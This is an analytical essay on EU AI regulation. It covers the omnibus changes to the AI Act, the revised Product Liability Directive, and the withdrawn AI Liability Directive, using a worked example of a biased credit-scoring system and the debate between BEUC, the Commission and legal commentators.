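The AI Act's scope narrows as machinery moves to its own sector's rules to avoid overlaps, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. Parliament had wanted to move many more products. In March 2026, BEUC's *Narrowed AI Act scope risks fragmentation and leaves major consumer risks unaddressed* warned that toys, smartwatches and medical devices could escape essential checks. Toys and medical devices stayed in the Act, but BEUC still objected to the machinery exemption and to new powers that let the Commission limit some duties later.

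The Commission had wanted to stop requiring developers to register systems that they had exempted from the high-risk rules. BEUC argued that, without registration, the public could not tell how often developers used the exemption. In May, BEUC noted that the final law keeps registration but requires less information. BEUC also criticised weaker protection for sensitive personal data and the extension of small-business concessions to larger firms, which the Commission's proposal had defined as companies with up to 750 employees.

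The omnibus also added protections. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent are banned from December 2026. BEUC had cautiously welcomed this ban but wanted lawmakers to check that it would not unintentionally affect open-source models. From 2 December, generative AI systems that were on the market before August must also mark their output as AI-generated.

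Critics of the omnibus disagree about what was wrong with the original Act. BEUC thinks the amendments weakened a law that already protected consumers too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demanded too much of high-risk systems, and that the omnibus postponed the problem without fixing it.

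## Compensation for harm caused by AI: the liability proposals

People harmed by AI have to seek compensation under liability law, not the AI Act. On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed a revised Product Liability Directive and a new AI Liability Directive to update that law. Oliveira da Silva criticised the AI Liability Directive in an interview with TechCrunch later that year. His objection was largely right about claims against developers of high-risk AI, but too broad for other claims. The EU adopted the revised Product Liability Directive in 2024, and the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive in 2025.

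### Strict liability and fault

Under strict liability, a company may have to pay compensation even if it was not careless, whereas fault-based liability requires the victim to show that the company caused the harm negligently or on purpose. The EU has had strict liability for defective products since 1985, but a claimant must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Most other claims depend on national fault-based rules, which vary by country.

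Fault can be very hard to prove when AI is involved. If a delivery robot hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian can easily show what happened, but may need internal records and an expert to show that somebody's carelessness caused the collision. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) acknowledged that such proof could be impossible or too expensive.

The revised Product Liability Directive extended strict liability to software, including AI. The AI Liability Directive would have kept national fault-based rules but made some things easier to prove. The table compares the two proposals and is based partly on *The European AI Liability Directives* (2022), by the legal scholar Philipp Hacker.

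| | Revised Product Liability Directive | AI Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Type of liability | Strict, under EU law | Fault-based, under national law |
| What it covered | Products, including all software | AI systems only |
| Whom a victim could sue | Manufacturers and some other companies in the supply chain | Developers, organisations using AI and, in some cases, consumers using it |
| What a claimant had to prove | Defect, damage and the link between them | Fault, damage and that the AI's output caused the damage |
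| Harm covered | Death, injury, property damage and data loss | Whatever national law compensates, which may include financial loss and discrimination |

Under Article 3 of the proposed AI Liability Directive, a court could order the developer or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence. Anyone who had not yet sued had to ask the company for the evidence and be refused before seeking an order, and had to give the court enough facts to make a claim plausible. If a defendant ignored the order, the court would presume that it had breached the duty in question.

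Article 4 dealt with causality. In a claim about AI, the defendant's fault must have affected the system's output, and the output must have caused the damage. The claimant still had to prove the fault and that the output caused the damage. But if the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, the court would presume that it had. The defendant could try to rebut this presumption.

The European Parliament had gone further in 2020, calling for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, according to its *AI liability directive* page. In the Commission's consultation, which received 233 responses, consumer groups, academics and members of the public strongly supported strict liability, but most businesses thought it disproportionate. The Commission decided to start with the presumption and consider strict liability in a later review, which would have come about seven years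 after the directive took effect.

In January 2022, BEUC set out its demands in *Adapting civil liability rules to the new digital technologies*, a consultation paper that lists Alexandre Biard, not Oliveira da Silva, as the contact. BEUC wanted to reverse the burden of proof in product liability cases, especially for complex products. It cited a Commission finding that 53% of rejected claims failed because the claimant could not prove the defect and its link to the damage. It also predicted that disclosure of technical data would do little for consumers, who often could not interpret it, and that companies would use trade secrets as an excuse to withhold it.

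### The objection in TechCrunch

TechCrunch's *Regulating the future* paraphrases Oliveira da Silva's objection to the AI Liability Directive. He argued that because the directive referred to the AI Act, consumers would in effect have to prove a breach of that Act to bring a claim.

According to the article, BEUC as a whole argued that companies would write the AI Act's technical documentation for regulators, so consumers might not understand it even if a court ordered companies to disclose it. The Commission replied that an expert could help the claimant, and that the defendant would pay for this if the claim was justified, subject to national rules. But the claimant might still have to pay the expert first and risk losing the money.

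The proposal's text supports Oliveira da Silva's argument about claims against developers of high-risk systems. Under Article 4(2), the presumption applied only if the claimant showed that the developer had breached at least one of five sets of AI Act duties. These covered training data quality, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, and correcting problems.

Article 4(4) created another obstacle. The court could not apply the presumption if the defendant showed that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. This gave companies a reason to disclose documents, but a claimant who received them might lose the presumption.

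In other cases, the objection was too broad:

- **Organisations using high-risk AI.** A claimant suing a bank, for example, could rely on a breach of other EU or national duties as well as the AI Act.
- **AI that is not high-risk.** A breach of any relevant duty of care could be enough, but the court first had to find that the causal link was excessively difficult to prove.
- **Disclosure.** A claimant did not have to prove a breach to get evidence, and a defendant's refusal to obey a court order could itself establish the breach.

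A claimant could also sue under ordinary national law without using the presumption, so TechCrunch's wording, that consumers had to prove a breach of the AI Act to bring a case, was not strictly accurate. Oliveira da Silva may have put the point more narrowly.

Hacker agreed with the practical concern. He expected claimants would generally have to prove violations of the AI Act and hire experts to do it. Even an expert might have to examine large amounts of data to determine whether a system's training data was representative, so claimants would have to pay for the analysis before they knew whether they had a case.

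### An example: a biased credit score

Suppose a bank buys a credit scoring system whose developer trained it on too little data about women. The system automatically rejects a woman who would have repaid her loan. She borrows from another lender and pays €900 more in interest.

Under the revised Product Liability Directive, the scoring software is a product, and she does not have to prove the developer was careless. But her claim fails because her only loss is money, and the directive covers only injury, property damage and similar harm. The Commission also thought discrimination was not a ground for a claim. Hacker believed courts could sometimes treat a discriminatory system as defective, but the directive would still not cover her extra interest. She cannot sue the bank under the directive either, because the bank only uses the software.

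The AI Liability Directive would have given her a better chance against the developer, since credit scoring is high-risk under the AI Act:

1. She asks the developer for records about its training data, and it refuses. She shows a court that men with similar finances got loans, and the court orders disclosure.
2. Her expert finds that the training data did not meet the AI Act's requirements. This establishes the developer's fault.
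3. She proves that the low score led to the refusal and cost her €900. Her national law must also allow compensation for purely financial loss.
4. The court finds that the poor data probably affected her score and presumes that it did. The developer can still win by showing that a properly trained system would also have rejected her, perhaps because of her existing debts.

The expert could easily cost more than €900. A claim like hers would make more sense as a representative action, which the proposal allowed.

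The applicant would know which bank refused her, but suing it could still be difficult if its mistake was failing to check the AI system's score. The presumption covered only the link between the fault and the AI's output, and the check would have come after the system produced the score. Hacker pointed out that the bank could therefore rebut the presumption easily.

The proposal also excluded decisions in which the AI only advised a person. If a loan officer had considered the score and then refused the loan, the woman could not have used the directive. The Commission reasoned that AI advice did not make a human decision harder to challenge. That is doubtful when the officer almost always follows the score, since the bias would still come from the system.

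Ursula Pachl made her own criticism of the proposals in BEUC's *EU liability rules to be modernised but contain AI services blind spot* (2022), saying that consumers would be better protected if a lawnmower shredded their shoes than if a credit scoring system discriminated against them. She was right about those two cases, because the lawnmower's owner would not have to prove fault. But the two losses also differ in kind, and product liability law had never covered purely financial loss, whether or not AI caused it.

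### Replies to BEUC

The Commission told TechCrunch that it had not proposed weaker protection for people harmed by AI. Strict liability would cover AI products like any other product, and the AI Liability Directive would help victims who had to rely on national fault-based rules. The Commission and BEUC could both be right, because the Commission was comparing people harmed by AI with people who suffered the same harm without AI, while BEUC was comparing users of AI services with users of defective products.

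Philipp Behrendt, a partner at the law firm Taylor Wessing, thought BEUC had misunderstood product liability. He said that existing law generally did not treat software as a product, and that the new rules would treat AI like other software. This is a good answer to the claim that consumers would have weaker protection against AI products than against other products. But BEUC's press release was mainly about AI-driven services, such as a bank's lending decisions, and the revised directive did not cover services as such.

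Katie Chandler, Taylor Wessing's head of product liability, was more positive about the package than BEUC. She called the disclosure duties "really significant" and thought the presumptions would make claims easier. She also said much would depend on the courts, and that wider strict liability could affect start-ups. The credit example supports both Chandler and Oliveira da Silva. The woman could see records that the developer would otherwise keep secret, but she would benefit from the presumption only if she used them to prove a breach of the AI Act.

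None of these replies directly answered Oliveira da Silva's objection. The Commission pointed out that the Product Liability Directive did not require anyone to prove a breach of the AI Act, but his objection was about the AI Liability Directive.

Hacker called both proposals "half-hearted" and thought the distinction between strict and fault-based liability was largely fictional. To prove a design defect, a claimant usually has to show that the manufacturer should have chosen a better design, which is close to proving that it breached a duty. If he is right, product liability claims are harder to win than BEUC's comparison suggests.

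Hacker wanted liability without proof of fault or defect for high-risk systems that should not cause harm when they work properly, such as autonomous vehicles and medical AI. Credit scoring is different because even a perfect system will reject some people, and banks would have to compensate applicants they had rightly refused. For credit scoring, he therefore proposed that courts presume a defect or fault, as well as causality, and let the company show that the system had worked properly. This would help the woman in the example more than the Commission's proposal would.

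Industry wanted narrower rules. In *Product liability and AI liability directives* (2023), the business federation BusinessEurope asked lawmakers to extend product liability only to software built into other products and to limit it to material damage.

BEUC published its detailed response, *Proposal for an AI Liability Directive*, on 2 May 2023. The paper's main example is an insurer that refuses someone a policy because its AI relied on biased or incorrect data. BEUC's web page for the paper lists no staff contact.

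### What happened to the proposals

The EU adopted the new Product Liability Directive on 23 October 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that go on the market or into service after that date, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). Some countries are late, including Austria, whose government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

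BEUC got several of the changes it had wanted. The directive covers software, and manufacturers can be liable for faulty updates or missing security updates while they control a product. It also removes the €500 threshold for property damage, which would have ruled out compensation for the shoes in Pachl's example unless they were worth more than that.

But the directive does not compensate purely financial loss, as *The Institutional Window* (2026) notes, so the woman in the credit example still could not use it. The same limit applies to AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. A company that sells an agent under its own brand can be strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent loses a customer's money, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

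The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of Parliament and the Council agreeing on it. It formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October. The withdrawal removed the link to the AI Act that Oliveira da Silva had criticised, but also the disclosure rules and presumption that would have helped claimants.

BEUC and five other groups, including Mozilla and the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, objected to the plan in a letter to the Commission on 7 April 2025. They accepted that the proposal had flaws but asked for new rules to replace it, including liability without fault. According to CDT's *Open Letter to the European Commission* (2025), the Product Liability Directive left two important gaps, as it did not cover discrimination or let people sue organisations that use AI, such as banks. Neither the letter nor BEUC's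 page about it, *Joint letter* (2025), mentions Oliveira da Silva.

One of the letter's main examples does not fully support its demand for liability without fault. The groups wrote that a consumer could not realistically prove that an insurer's AI system had caused the harm. Liability without fault would not solve this problem, because the consumer would still have to prove causality. Consumers would also need access to evidence, a presumption of causality or both.

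The groups argued more convincingly that, without EU rules, a victim's chances depend on national law and companies have to deal with 27 systems. CEPA's *Europe struggles to address AI liability* makes a similar point from the companies' side, warning that small firms would suffer most from the uncertainty. The groups added, correctly, that liability rules would impose no compliance duties before a product goes on sale, though companies might still have to pay more for insurance.

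The debate resumed in 2026, partly because of incidents involving AI agents. In an October interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, a centre-left member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new European approach. Later that month, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the centrist parties allied with Commission President Ursula von der Leyen were divided over whether to bring AI liability rules back.
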